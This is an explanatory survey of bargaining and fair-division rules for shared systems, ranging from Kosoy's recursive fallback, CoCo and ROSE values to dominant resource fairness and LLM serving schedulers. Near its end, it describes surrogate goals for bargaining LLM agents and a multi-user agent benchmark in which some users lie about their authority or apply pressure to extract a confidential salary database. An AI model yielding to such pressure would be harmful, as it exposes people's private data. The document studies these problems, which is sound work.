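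Each of these has problems. Inspecting minds would deal with lies most directly, but it requires users' consent and technology that doesn't exist. Old data would not contain lies aimed at the system, but in Kosoy's own view, people have always pretended to hold values that brought them status. Built-in assumptions could expose someone who claims that 99 galaxies are worse than death, but probably not someone who pretends to like bullfights.

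Kosoy noted that most known mechanisms for rewarding honesty rely on money, which doesn't seem to apply here, and that many impossibility theorems cover the rest. The best known, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, concerns voting rules that can select any of three or more options and let voters rank them in any order. Under any such rule, either one voter decides everything or someone can sometimes gain by lying.

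Stanford describes a solution that works when preferences have a simple structure. Suppose the options lie on a line, such as temperatures for a shared room, and everyone prefers options closer to their own ideal. The system can then choose the median of the stated ideals. A user who wants a higher temperature than the median can change the result only by claiming to want one below the median, which would make the room colder. This might work for a few shared settings, but wishes about whole worlds don't lie on a single line.

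## Choosing the fallback when users can threaten or spite one another

A lawyer who claims that her client would rather die than accept fewer than 40 units is trying to raise the client's fallback. This pays because the fallback largely decides a bargain. Suppose two users have M units to divide, value every unit equally, and would have d₁ and d₂ if they failed to agree. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give each user their fallback plus half of what remains, so the first user gets

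d₁ + (M − d₁ − d₂) / 2 = M/2 + (d₁ − d₂) / 2

Only the difference between the two users' fallbacks affects their shares. A user gains half a unit for every unit added to their own fallback or taken off the other user's. A user can therefore gain as much by preparing to hurt the other as by preparing to do without them.

### Fallbacks that fail

One candidate for the fallback is the maximin payoff, the highest utility each user could guarantee whatever the others did. In a large group, however, Alice's maximin payoff is what she gets when everyone else is trying to create the worst possible world for her. Kosoy considered this an unhealthy starting point. If Alice and Bob divide 100 units, and Bob could push her down to −100 while she couldn't harm him, the formula gives Bob everything. One reader defended this fallback because bargaining from it can never make anyone worse off. Kosoy replied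 that not existing is usually at least as good as the maximin payoff and can be far better, so the guarantee is worth little.

A world without people is a less cruel fallback, but a single user who prefers it can block every improvement, as in Kosoy's proposal for private worlds.

*Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (Soileau, 2008) studies a third candidate for the fallback between two people. If they can't agree, a fair lottery picks one of them to choose the outcome, within reasonable limits. A user has no reason to lie about her favourite outcome, because she gets it if she is picked. With eight billion users, someone who wanted everybody dead would have only a one in eight billion chance of being picked. But the lottery doesn't protect people whom many others want to control. If Ruth and 15 others were the only users, and all 15 wanted her to live by Hugo's religion, she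 would have a 15/16 chance of having to.

### Kosoy's recursive rule

Kosoy later proposed deriving the fallback from what the system would do for smaller groups. For a single user, the system maximizes that user's utility. For a larger group, it considers each member j in turn, imagines a world in which j doesn't exist, and works out which outcome the rule would select for the others. If x₋ⱼ is that outcome, user i's fallback is

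dᵢ = the minimum of uᵢ(x₋ⱼ) over all users j in the group

If several outcomes tie for a smaller group, the system uses the one that is worst for i. It then applies the Nash solution with these fallbacks.

The minimum usually comes from the world in which i is missing. Kosoy didn't use that world alone, because it could then be impossible to give every user at least their fallback. Suppose only one of two people can live, and each would rather it were the other. Each does best in the world without themselves, but only one of them can get that outcome. With the minimum, every outcome x₋ⱼ gives all users at least their fallback, so there is always an outcome they could agree on.

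In her example, each selfish user gets a utility of 1 if they exist and 0 if they don't. Another user, whom we'll call Yuri, wants nobody to exist and loses 1 unit of utility for every selfish user who exists.

With one selfish user, Sam, there are two smaller groups to consider. If the system serves only Sam, he exists, which gives him 1 and Yuri −1. If it serves only Yuri, Sam doesn't exist and both get 0. The lowest of these utilities are 0 for Sam and −1 for Yuri. If Sam exists with probability p, he gains p over his fallback, and Yuri gains −p − (−1) = 1 − p. The Nash solution maximizes

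p × (1 − p)

which is highest when p is 1/2.

Now add a second selfish user, Tess. If the system serves Sam and Tess without Yuri, both exist and Yuri gets −2. If it serves Sam and Yuri without Tess, the previous result applies, so Sam exists with probability 1/2, Yuri gets −1/2 and Tess gets 0. The group without Sam is the mirror image. The fallbacks are therefore 0 for Sam, 0 for Tess and −2 for Yuri. Since Sam and Tess are in the same position, they have the same probability p of existing, and the system maximizes

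p × p × (2 − 2p)

The product is highest at p = 2/3. With n selfish users, the product is pⁿ × (n − np), which is highest at p = n/(n + 1). Because of Yuri's wish, the expected number of people who don't exist is then n/(n + 1), which is slightly less than one however large the population.

Kosoy called the rule resistant to outliers, but its resistance fades quickly if several users share Yuri's wish. Suppose there are two of them. Removing one leaves a world in which the other has already bargained the population down, and that smaller population becomes the fallback for both. They then bargain for a further reduction. Repeating the calculation for m such users gives each selfish user a probability of

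n/(n + 1) × n/(n + 2) × … × n/(n + m)

The table compares this with letting a randomly chosen user decide, assuming that a selfish user would let everyone live.

| Users like Yuri among 100 selfish users | Chance of existing, Kosoy's rule | Chance of existing, random user decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 5 | 86.3% | 95.2% |
| 10 | 58.8% | 90.9% |
| 20 | 14.0% | 83.3% |

Kosoy said that people would disappear only if enough users had a sufficiently strong preference for it, but a tiny minority can be enough. For example, with eight billion selfish users, 100,000 users like Yuri, or one in 80,000, would reduce everyone else's chance to about 54 percent.

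The rule does better against threats. As far as Kosoy could tell, threats don't affect the result, because the definition doesn't refer to what users could do to each other. It still gives full weight to users' preferences about what happens to other users.

### Removing preferences instead of people

The reader who had defended the maximin fallback also objected to calculating with worlds in which real people don't exist. Kosoy answered that these worlds are only steps in a calculation, but agreed that it might be better to give less weight to nosy preferences, as her two-stage procedure does.

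She also offered an amended version, in which everyone may exist in every world the system considers. To find the outcome for a group without j, the system ignores j's preferences, so it doesn't have to guess what the world would be like without j. However, some fallbacks can then be worse than death. If Hugo wanted Ruth to suffer, a system that served only Hugo would make her suffer, and that suffering could become her fallback. Kosoy still considered the amended version resistant to threats, because the rule itself gives nobody a reason to harm anyone.

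Yuri has less influence if the others care about one another. Suppose they are altruists, whose utility is the number of altruists alive. With two altruists, a system that served Yuri and only one of them would save half of the altruists on average. That half becomes each altruist's fallback when the system serves all three users. If f is the fraction who live, the system maximizes (f − 1/2)² × (1 − f), and the answer is 5/6. Kosoy's general formula is 1 − 1/(n + 1)!, where the exclamation mark means the product of all whole numbers up to n + 1. With ten altruists, each has about one chance in 40 million of not existing, compared with one in 11 for ten selfish users. (The formula fits the amended version. Under the original rule, the fraction for two altruists is only 3/4.)

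Both versions require a separate bargain for every possible group of users. Thirty users can form more than a billion groups, so a system with many users would need a shortcut.

*Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (Ray and Vohra, 2024) studies a related recursion, in which groups can threaten to leave and bargain on their own, and each group's threat must respect the threats of the smaller groups within it. But the paper treats these threats as limits on the final bargain instead of adding them to the fallback. Suppose Alice could secure 40 of 100 units elsewhere. Adding those 40 units to her fallback raises her share from 50 to 70, while treating them as a limit leaves her share at 50, because she already gets more than 40.

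### Why the CoCo value rewards threats

An older approach deliberately lets threats determine the fallback. As Treutlein explains, in Nash's 1953 model two people each choose what they will do if they fail to agree. These plans determine the fallback, which in turn determines the Nash solution. Each person therefore picks the plan that leads to the best final bargain for them, even if it would be a bad plan to carry out.

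If the two can pay each other money, and each values every dollar equally, the final bargain depends only on the difference d₁ − d₂. The first person tries to make it as large as possible and the second as small as possible. Let V be the difference when both do this as well as they can, and M the most they could earn together. The first person then gets

M/2 + V/2

and the second gets M/2 − V/2. Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai named this the CoCo value, for "cooperative-competitive". The two cooperate to earn M, and an imaginary contest determines who pays whom.

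Suppose Bob controls a computing cluster. He can use it for himself, which is worth $40 to him and nothing to Alice, or for a shared project, which is worth $30 to him and $70 to her. Alice's only possible action is to pay him. The shared project gives them the highest total, $100. In the contest, Bob would use the cluster for himself and finish $40 ahead. The CoCo value therefore gives him half the total plus half his lead, or $50 + $20 = $70, and gives Alice the remaining $30. To reach this split, Bob runs the shared project and Alice pays him $40.

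Now suppose Bob finds a way to destroy $50 worth of Alice's property at no cost to himself. In the contest, he would finish $90 ahead, so his share rises to $95 and hers falls to $5, without him having to destroy anything. Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on decision theory, makes the general point in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that someone who gains the power to do harm that another person would pay $1,000 to avoid can demand $500 for not using it. If everyone expects the CoCo value to be used, they have a reason to invent ways to harm one another.

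The essay is part of Diffractor's series *Unifying Bargaining*, which connects the CoCo value to two other solutions. One is the Shapley value, a rule for sharing what a group earns. Each member gets the average amount by which their joining would raise the group's earnings, taken over every order in which the members could join. If Bob and Carol can each earn $30 with Alice's machine, and nobody can earn anything any other way, Alice gets $30 and the others get $15 each. The CoCo value for many people uses the same average, but replaces each group's earnings with how far ahead the group would finish in a contest against everyone else. A person's share therefore depends on the harm they can help inflict as well as what they produce.

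The CoCo value's other connection is to the Nash solution, and it holds even without money. At any Pareto-optimal outcome, the users' weights can serve as exchange rates between their utilities. We can use these rates to convert everyone's utility into an imaginary currency, calculate the CoCo value, and convert it back. For most outcomes, this gives a different set of utilities, often one that is impossible to achieve. An outcome is an equilibrium if the calculation gives back the same utilities. When users simply bargain from a given fallback, the equilibrium is the Nash solution. For example, when Bob's utility was the square root of his units, the Nash solution gave him 33.3 of 100. At that division, one unit of his utility trades for about 11.5 of Alice's, so his utility of 5.77 is worth 66.7, the same as hers. Diffractor later found that Harsanyi had derived the same equilibrium in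 a different way in 1963.

Kosoy wasn't convinced that rewarding threats is a flaw. She suggested that it looks ugly because people care about each other and already live under moral agreements that a return to open threats would dissolve. A rule that rewards threats may describe ideal bargaining between strangers well, but that is a weak reason to build it into a shared system, because users who know the rule in advance can acquire weapons before the system starts.

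### Fallbacks that people would carry out

Diffractor traced the problem to one of the assumptions behind the CoCo value, that gaining new options never makes a person worse off. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver whose car was built without a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. Having a steering wheel would make him worse off, because the opponent could then demand that he swerve sometimes. It may be reasonable to give way to someone who truly has no choice, but that doesn't justify rewarding someone who chose to be dangerous.

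Diffractor's first remedy was to accept only fallbacks that the users would willingly carry out. Each user's plan must be the best response to the other's if talks fail, leaving aside the plan's effect on the bargain. The users may also coordinate through a shared random signal, as drivers do with a traffic light. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, and computers can find one efficiently.

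There are usually many such equilibria, though, and users would disagree about which to use. A reader also noted that people would have a reason to change their own preferences before bargaining, so that hurting others really would be their best response. A small change would be enough. If Bob gets one cent's worth of pleasure from destroying Alice's property, he would willingly do it after a failed negotiation. Alice's fallback then drops by $50, and her share from $30 to about $5. Another suggestion was to use whatever actually happens when bargaining breaks down, but nobody observes this when people avoid the conflict.

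### The ROSE value

Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE value, limits what spite can earn. The name stands for "random-order surplus extraction". For two users who can pay each other, it averages two imaginary negotiations in which different users move first:

1. The first user commits to an action and assumes that the other will respond selfishly.
2. The first user offers the other just enough money to choose the response with the highest total value instead, and keeps the rest.
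3. The second user accepts that the first can secure this amount, but proposes that they do whatever earns the most in total, and keeps everything above it.

When Alice moves first in the original example, she knows that Bob can get $40 on his own. She pays him $10 to run the shared project, which leaves her with $60. When Bob moves first, the most he can secure is also $40, so the ROSE value is $60 for Alice and $40 for Bob. Bob's power to destroy Alice's property doesn't change this, because using it would lower her result whatever else he did but wouldn't increase what he could earn. If destroying it were worth one cent to him, he would get one cent more.

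Conditional threats still work to some extent. Suppose Alice, instead of Bob, acquires a weapon. She can set it to cost Bob $100 if he uses the cluster for himself. When she moves first, his best selfish response is now the shared project, so she no longer has to pay him and gets $70. When Bob moves first, she still gets $60, so her average is $65.

| What the users can do | CoCo value for Alice and Bob | ROSE value for Alice and Bob |
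|---|---|---|
| Bob chooses how to use the cluster | $30 and $70 | $60 and $40 |
| Bob can also destroy $50 of Alice's property | $5 and $95 | $60 and $40 |
| Alice can punish Bob for using the cluster for himself | $70 and $30 | $65 and $35 |

Under the ROSE value, a threat's effect depends on what the threatener could gain from it, so a punishment of $1 million would have the same effect as one of $100. Under the CoCo value, the effect can grow without limit as the punishment becomes more severe.

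This protection also means that, in the first row, Bob gets only what he could have had without cooperating, although the shared project depends on him. A reader gave the example of a baker who can either give his bread to Alice or throw it away. Under the ROSE value, she owes him a cent. The same reader noted that the baker could solve this by negotiating before he bakes, when refusing would save him the cost of the ingredients. Withholding help and threatening harm can look identical in a table of utilities, so a rule that doesn't reward threats may also give too little to users whose help is needed. If both users must consent to a deal, however, ROSE divides the gain from a sale equally, as the Nash solution does.

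Diffractor first tried to extend ROSE to larger groups by combining it with the Shapley value, but this gave some users less than they could have secured by refusing to cooperate. The repaired version averages over every order in which all the users could move, and Diffractor proved that it always gives each user at least their maximin payoff.

### Several ROSE outcomes

Without money, ROSE uses an imaginary currency as before, and may then give several answers. Carol and Dan's original choice is an example, with one policy that gives both 0.75 and two that give one of them 1 and the other 0. A ROSE outcome is any Pareto-optimal outcome at which both users fall equally far short of their maximum, measured at that outcome's exchange rate. There are three:

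- Carol and Dan both get 0.75.
- Carol gets 0.5 and Dan gets 0.83, through a lottery that gives Dan his favourite policy a third of the time and otherwise selects the equal one.
- Carol gets 0.83 and Dan gets 0.5, through the opposite lottery.

The outcome that favours Dan shows why the unequal outcomes qualify. Near it, Carol gains 3 units of utility for each unit Dan loses, so each unit of Dan's counts as three of hers. Carol is 0.5 short of her maximum, and Dan is 0.17 short of his, which is also 0.5 in Carol's units.

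Diffractor suggested bargaining again over which ROSE outcome to choose, with each user's worst ROSE result as the new fallback. In this example, Carol's worst result rises from 0.5 to 0.67 after the second round and 0.72 after the third, and all three outcomes move towards the equal one. But Diffractor hadn't proved that this always happens, or that a ROSE outcome always exists without money. Stubborn users could also keep fighting over the small differences that remain.

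Despite this ambiguity, ROSE outcomes have two attractive properties. Each is at least as good for both users as a coin toss over who gets their favourite outcome, which isn't always true of the Nash solution. And making the fallback worse has no effect unless it lets one user demand more before the other would rather walk away. If Carol and Dan learned that sharks would eat them both if their negotiation failed, neither would have to concede more, since each could already have demanded everything.

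### Making failure less harmful

All of these rules require users to agree on the same one, and AI systems that bargain for different owners might not. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 essay, describes two systems that each announce a demand and a fallback plan in case talks fail. One of the essay's examples is dividing computing capacity among stakeholders. The systems can bind themselves beforehand, for instance by promising never to accept less than half. If they lock in incompatible demands, both carry out their fallback plans. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, points out that systems could lock in such demands by accident. Each might commit a successor to demanding 60 percent before it could verify that the other had done the same.

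A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they would have used. They don't have to agree on a fair division or even on what would happen without the change. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates the idea with a version of Chicken.

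| Choices of the two players | Original utilities | Utilities with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
| The first dares and the second swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| The first swerves and the second dares | 1 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and herself 0. She would never do this in the original game, because swerving is always better. Under the agreement, each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and they reveal their notes together. They have promised to act on the notes in a way that produces the results in the last column. For example, if the first player wrote "dare" and the second wrote "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays her 3. If both wrote "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve.

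Every utility in the last column is half the original plus 2.5, so the players face the same strategic problem as before. In both games, daring is better than swerving only if the other player dares less than a sixth of the time. A crash is now less bad, but swerving is also better than it was, so neither player has a reason to dare more often. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that such improvements are much more common in randomly generated games if players can pay each other. If they can also trade with outsiders who bet on the result, an improvement exists in nearly every game where one side's gain isn't always the other's loss.

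A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. An owner gives an AI agent an extra goal that nobody else cares about, and makes the agent respond to threats against that goal exactly as it would to threats against the owner's real interests. If the new goal is slightly easier to threaten, a blackmailer will target it instead, and carrying out the threat harms nothing the owner values. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) applies this approach to agents built on language models, and notes that, unlike a commitment never to give in, it doesn't harm the other party.

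These methods address the damage from failed threats, but they don't change anyone's bargaining power. If Bob can extract $95 from Alice by threatening her property, a surrogate goal would protect the property, but she would still pay him. ROSE addresses the profit from successful threats like this one.

A party that expects a safe Pareto improvement might also make higher demands from the start, as Dai feared when he discussed softer penalties for the AI lawyers. The players in Chicken have no such incentive once the game is fixed. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that others would refuse to take part if a party raised its demands this way. It is considering whether to require that a party's demands be the same whether or not the other side joins, or the same whether or not the party expected it to join. Surrogate goals may also have to come before any other commitment, because an agent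 that sets its demands first has nothing at stake in the threats that follow.

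## Shared computers whose users come and go

The rules described so far divide things among a fixed list of users, but people log in to shared computers, run jobs and leave at all hours, so the system has to divide processors and memory among whoever is there. What these users want is much simpler than a particular distant future, so computer scientists have been able to work out in detail what should happen to existing shares when somebody new arrives. The axioms of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky leave that question open.

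### Dominant resource fairness

*Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposed a widely used rule for dividing several computing resources at once. It extends an older rule for a single resource, max-min fairness, which makes the smallest share as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on, without giving anyone more than they can use. If three people share a processor and one wants only 20 percent of it, the other two get 40 percent each. Alice and Bob had 100 units to divide and Bob could use only 20, so Alice would get 80 and Bob would get 20.

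An equal share is less obvious when there are several resources. Suppose a cluster has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of Mina's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, and each of Percy's needs 3 processors and 1 GB. A user's dominant resource is the one their tasks use the largest fraction of. One of Mina's tasks uses 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so her dominant resource is memory. One of Percy's uses 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so his is processors. The rule gives both users the same fraction of their dominant resource and makes that fraction as large as possible.

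If Mina runs x tasks and Percy runs y, this means

2x/9 = y/3, with x + 3y ≤ 9 and 4x + y ≤ 18

The equation gives y = 2x/3, so the tasks use x + 2x = 3x processors in total. With 9 processors, x = 3 and y = 2, so Mina can run three tasks and Percy two. She then has two thirds of the memory (12 of 18 GB), and he has two thirds of the processors (6 of 9). The remaining 4 GB stay idle because all the processors are in use.

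| Rule | Mina's tasks | Percy's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each resource for each user | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Dominant resource fairness | 3 | 2 |
| Nash solution, or trade from equal incomes | 4.09 | 1.64 |

(The fractions assume a user can run part of a task.) Both users do better than they would with half of everything. A user's dominant share is also the number of tasks they run divided by the number they could run with the whole cluster to themselves, which is 4.5 for Mina and 3 for Percy. So in this example the rule gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution when the fallback is that nobody runs anything.

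The market is easier to exploit. If Percy claims that each of his tasks needs 2 GB instead of 1 GB, he can run 1.8 tasks instead of 1.64 when users trade from equal incomes. Under dominant resource fairness, neither this lie nor any other would help him. To see why, assume that every task needs some of each resource. The rule raises all dominant shares together until a resource runs out. If a lie let Percy run more tasks, his stated dominant share would have to be higher than before, and so would everyone else's. The users would then need more of the resource that had already run out, which is impossible.

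Claiming that he could use 25 units helped Bob under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but it would gain him nothing under max-min fairness, because he would get 25 units and have no use for 5 of them.

If Paula, who has the same needs as Percy, now joins and the system can redivide everything at once, each user's dominant share drops from two thirds to 40 percent. Mina runs 1.8 tasks, and Percy and Paula run 1.2 each. Neither Mina nor Percy gains from Paula's arrival, so the example satisfies population monotonicity.

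### Whether past use should count

*Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (2021) points out that when users' needs vary, redividing resources by max-min fairness at every moment can be very unfair over a longer period, because it ignores how much each user received before.

Suppose a machine supplies 12 units a day. On Monday only Alice has work, so she gets all 12. On Tuesday she and Bob could each use 12, and they get 6 each. Over the two days she has had 18 units and he has had 6.

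A system that tracks past use could give Bob all the capacity on Tuesday, so that he and Alice both end up with 12. But the capacity Alice used on Monday would otherwise have gone to waste, and counting it against her gives her a reason to leave the machine idle. Karma, a scheduling system from 2023, is designed to even out users' totals without discouraging them from using spare capacity. Users earn credits by lending capacity they don't need and spend them when they borrow.

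### Arrivals when nothing can be taken back

Sometimes the system can't take resources back, because users have already consumed them or committed them to a long project. Kash, Procaccia and Shah studied this case in *No Agent Left Behind* (2014). In their model, users arrive one at a time and never leave. On arrival, each user states the fixed proportions in which her tasks use the resources. The system can add to a user's share later but can't reduce it. It knows from the start how many users, n, will come, as a university does when it builds a cluster for its faculty.

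Kash and colleagues wanted a rule to meet four conditions:

- Each user gets, from the moment she arrives, something at least as good as 1/n of every resource.
- No user prefers another user's share to her own.
- No user can gain at any point by misstating her needs.
- After k arrivals, no other way of dividing k/n of each resource among those k users would be better for one of them and at least as good for the rest.

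The last condition limits waste. The first k users are jointly entitled to k/n of each resource, and the rule should allocate at least one resource up to that limit.

With three or more users and at least two resources, no rule can both prevent envy and meet the last condition. Suppose that three users will come. Percy arrives first, and his tasks now take nine times as large a fraction of the processors as of the memory. Mina arrives second, with the opposite needs. At least two thirds of one resource must now be in use. If Percy and Mina each had less than 60 percent of their dominant resource, together they would use less than 60 + 60/9 percent, or two thirds, of the processors and of the memory, so at least one of them must have 60 percent or more. If Percy does, and the third user, Paula, has the same needs as he does, she can get at most 40 percent of the processors and will envy him.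 If Mina does, a third user with her needs would envy her.

The difficulty is that the system doesn't know who will come next. If it knew that Paula was coming, it could give the extra resources to Mina, whom Paula would not envy. *Temporal Fair Division* (2024) notes that later work got significantly better guarantees using even partial information about the future, such as statistics on likely arrivals or machine-generated predictions.

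Dropping either condition entirely makes the problem easy but gives unattractive rules. An equal split, in which each user gets 1/n of everything on arrival, prevents envy but wastes resources. A "dynamic dictatorship" gives every later user a dominant share of 1/n and the first user whatever else the group is entitled to. Kash and colleagues also use it to show how hard it can be to spot a profitable lie. If some users don't need every resource, the first user can gain by overstating one of his needs. His share falls from a half to a quarter after the second user arrives, but he ends with five eighths after the fourth, when honesty would have left him with a half.

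Kash and colleagues therefore weakened one condition at a time. Their first mechanism, Dynamic DRF, uses resources fully but allows some envy. Each time a user arrives, it raises the smallest dominant shares together until some resource reaches the k/n limit. A user may envy someone who came before her, but only if that person has received nothing since her own arrival.

Their second mechanism, Cautious LP, allows no envy and instead holds back enough resources to satisfy whoever might arrive later. Although future users' needs could vary endlessly, Kash and colleagues proved that the system only has to consider cases in which all the remaining newcomers have the same needs as one of the users already present. It can then find the allocation by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints. Under both mechanisms, users can't gain by lying about their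 needs, and everyone gets at least the value of an equal split.

| Mechanism | Processors in use before Paula arrives | Dominant share of Percy and of Mina | Dominant share of Paula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 37.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Dynamic DRF | 66.7% | 60.0% | 33.3% |
| Cautious LP | 52.6% | 47.4% | 47.4% |

Cautious LP ends with the same division as if all three had arrived together. But Paula may take a year to arrive, and until then Percy and Mina have to do without resources that nobody is using.

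Kash and colleagues compared Dynamic DRF and Cautious LP using records of real jobs from a Google cluster over seven hours in 2011. They drew groups of 20 or 100 jobs at random, treated each job as a user who needed processors and memory, and averaged the results of 1,000 simulations. The sum of all dominant shares was nearly identical under both mechanisms. The smallest dominant share was higher under Dynamic DRF while few users had arrived and higher under Cautious LP towards the end, when it came close to the best possible value. Users arrived in random order and none left, so the test does not cover the constant turnover of a working cluster.

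Both mechanisms depend on knowing n. If the number of future users has no limit, a guaranteed share of 1/n could be arbitrarily small, and a system that can't take resources back can't safely give the first user anything.

### Taking resources back

If the system can reclaim resources, it no longer has to prepare for every possible newcomer, but it must decide how much existing users may keep. Segal-Halevi (2016) analysed this choice in *Redividing the Cake*, using cloud computing, radio frequencies and land reform as examples. He measured a new division by two numbers between 0 and 1, r and w. Each of the n users should get at least r/n of the total value by her own estimate, and each existing user should keep at least a fraction w of the value she had before. Newcomers want a high r, while existing users want a high w.

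Segal-Halevi proved that a system can guarantee every user at least a fraction r of an equal share, and every existing user at least a fraction w of what they already held, if r + w is at most 1. Suppose one user holds 100 identical units and nine others arrive. With r and w both set to one half, the system can give each user the average of their old holding and an equal share of 10 units. The original owner then has 55 units and each newcomer has 5.

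If r + w is above 1, the guarantee can fail. The newcomers' shares add up to r × (n − 1)/n of everything, which approaches r as their number grows. The original owner's share then falls toward 1 − r, which is less than w.

The resource can vary in quality, as land and times of day do. Suppose again that r is one half. Under a fair division, some parts of the old owner's holdings would go to newcomers. The owner cuts each of these parts into two pieces that he values equally. The newcomer who would have received that part takes the piece she prefers, and the owner keeps the other. The procedure assumes that people are honest about how they value the pieces.

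The method can leave users with many scattered fragments of time, which doesn't suit a job that must run without interruption. If each user must receive a single interval, no method can always guarantee every user a fixed positive fraction of a fair share and also let every existing owner keep a fixed positive fraction of what they had. Segal-Halevi's alternative gives every user at least a third of a fair share but protects only most existing owners. With nine users, for example, at least six keep a third or more of what they had.

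He also interprets w politically. Landowners who think a revolt has a 40 percent chance of taking everything from them should accept a reform that lets them keep 60 percent. Their share then depends on how dangerous the landless are, much as shares in bargaining depend on threats.

The protection is weaker when users keep arriving, because w applies to what an owner held immediately before each redivision. With w at one half, ten redivisions could reduce the protected amount to less than a thousandth of the original holding, and the owner would then have to rely on r.

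*Dynamic Fair Division Problem with General Valuations* (Li, Li and Li, 2018) studies a long series of arrivals and departures in which the system may disturb only one existing user per arrival. Some disturbance is unavoidable, because if the first user already holds everything the second wants, the second gets nothing unless the system takes something from the first.

When users care only about how much they hold, a simple method is to give each newcomer half of the largest existing share, which ensures that no share is ever more than twice as large as another. The problem is much harder when users value the resources differently. Li and colleagues let the newcomer choose which user to take from and which pieces to take, within limits that protect those who already have little. After i arrivals, each user has at least 1/(2(3 + ln i)) of an equal share, which is only about a twentieth after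 1,000 arrivals.

Envy is even harder to limit. Li and colleagues imagine that every newcomer wants only what the first user currently holds. To keep each newcomer from envying the first user too much, the system has to reduce the first user's share repeatedly, until the first user envies the second. The researchers prove that under any method that gives out resources, one of n users can value another's share at roughly n/log n times their own. This is a worst case, and real users are unlikely to have preferences that follow this pattern so exactly.

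Li and colleagues handle departures by reclaiming the departing user's resources and leaving them idle, which preserves their guarantees but would waste capacity on a busy cluster. *Controlled Dynamic Fair Division* considers systems where even one disturbance per arrival is too many, and finds that fairness declines only logarithmically with the longest stretch of arrivals without any disturbance. Departures and changing needs have received less attention than arrivals. In a 2019 lecture, Shah, one of the inventors of Dynamic DRF, described fair division in changing environments as a new area that researchers knew little about.

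### Learning a compromise

A system could also meet all the conditions approximately, instead of weakening one and meeting the rest exactly. In *Trading Utility for Dynamic Fairness in Multiple Resource Division with Sequential Demand*, Jiang, El Husseini and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to do this. When a user arrives, the network receives the user's needs, the remaining resources, the earlier allocations and the fraction of users who have arrived so far. It returns a number that determines how much of the request to grant, up to what is left. In a second version, the network can also add to earlier users' shares.

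During training, the network receives a penalty when a user gets less than an equal split, envies another user, or belongs to a group that leaves too much of its entitlement unused. Jiang and colleagues tried 70 combinations of weights for these penalties. They used two sets of records from Alibaba's data centres, which contained 7,853 and 8,152 requests for processors, memory and graphics chips, and a third set of 4,619 entries from Microsoft's Azure cloud. They divided the requests into overlapping windows of ten consecutive users and repeated the tests with longer windows.

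Jiang and colleagues report that the network met users' needs substantially better than dominant resource fairness and Cautious LP did, at comparable levels of fairness. They show the size of the improvement only in graphs, and the numbers they print are correlations across the training runs. Runs with less envy tended to meet users' needs less well, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 in absolute value. Needs were better met in runs that used more of the group's entitlement, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.95. The second result suggests that a designer can penalize idle resources without separately rewarding satisfaction, since adding such a reward made little difference.

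However, the measure of satisfaction favours early users. It averages over everyone present after each arrival and then over all ten arrivals, so the first user counts ten times and the last only once. The early averages also cover fewer people, which gives each person more weight. If shares never change, an extra unit for the first user raises the measure about 29 times as much as an extra unit for the tenth. Some of the reported improvement could therefore come from giving more to early users. The training also includes no penalty for rewarding lies, whereas users gain nothing by lying under Dynamic DRF and Cautious LP.

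### Sharing a language model

Companies that run language models also divide computing capacity among a changing set of accounts. Many limit the number of requests per minute, which leaves capacity unused when other accounts send few requests and counts a one-line question the same as a request to summarize a book. In *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, Sheng and colleagues (2024) proposed instead counting tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

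One scheduler keeps a counter of the tokens it has processed for each account, giving output tokens a higher weight because they take more work. Whenever there is room for another request, it takes one from the waiting account with the lowest counter. Suppose an output token counts twice as much as an input token. A request with 1,000 input and 500 output tokens adds 2,000 to the counter, while one with 200 input and 100 output tokens adds 400. An account sending the short requests therefore gets five answers for each one that an account sending the long requests gets.

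When an account returns after a pause, the scheduler raises its counter to the lowest level among the accounts already waiting. This prevents anyone from saving up unused turns and then blocking everyone else, so Bob would get no compensation on Tuesday for being idle on Monday. Sheng and colleagues proved that if two accounts always have requests waiting, the difference in the service they receive never exceeds a fixed limit. The rule applies to accounts rather than people, so a person with two accounts gets two turns.

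Later schedulers try to share the machine fairly with less computation. If consecutive requests begin with the same long document, a model can reuse much of its earlier work, but strict turn-taking separates such requests. *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (Cao et al., 2025) describes a scheduler that groups similar requests until an account has used up its current quota. This makes the accounts' shares slightly less equal in the short run, but the machine can serve all of them faster.

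### One assistant for a whole team

A scheduler decides whose request a model answers next. An assistant that works for a whole team must also decide what to do when its users' requests conflict. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe this decision as maximizing a weighted sum of the users' utilities, subject to rules about authority and confidentiality. They point out that developers usually train models on conversations with a single user, and that the models they tested had no separate channels for different users, so several people's messages reached the model as one block of text with names attached.

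They tested 26 models on three tasks. In the first, users of different rank give conflicting instructions, and the assistant must select the valid ones and carry them out. For example, a chief executive orders a halt to development of a new model while an engineer asks to continue. In the second, the assistant guards confidential information, such as a salary database, and must answer authorized users and refuse others. Some of the others lie about their authority or apply pressure. In the third, the assistant must find a meeting time for people who may reveal their availability only when asked.

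The four models with the highest averages scored as follows, out of 100.

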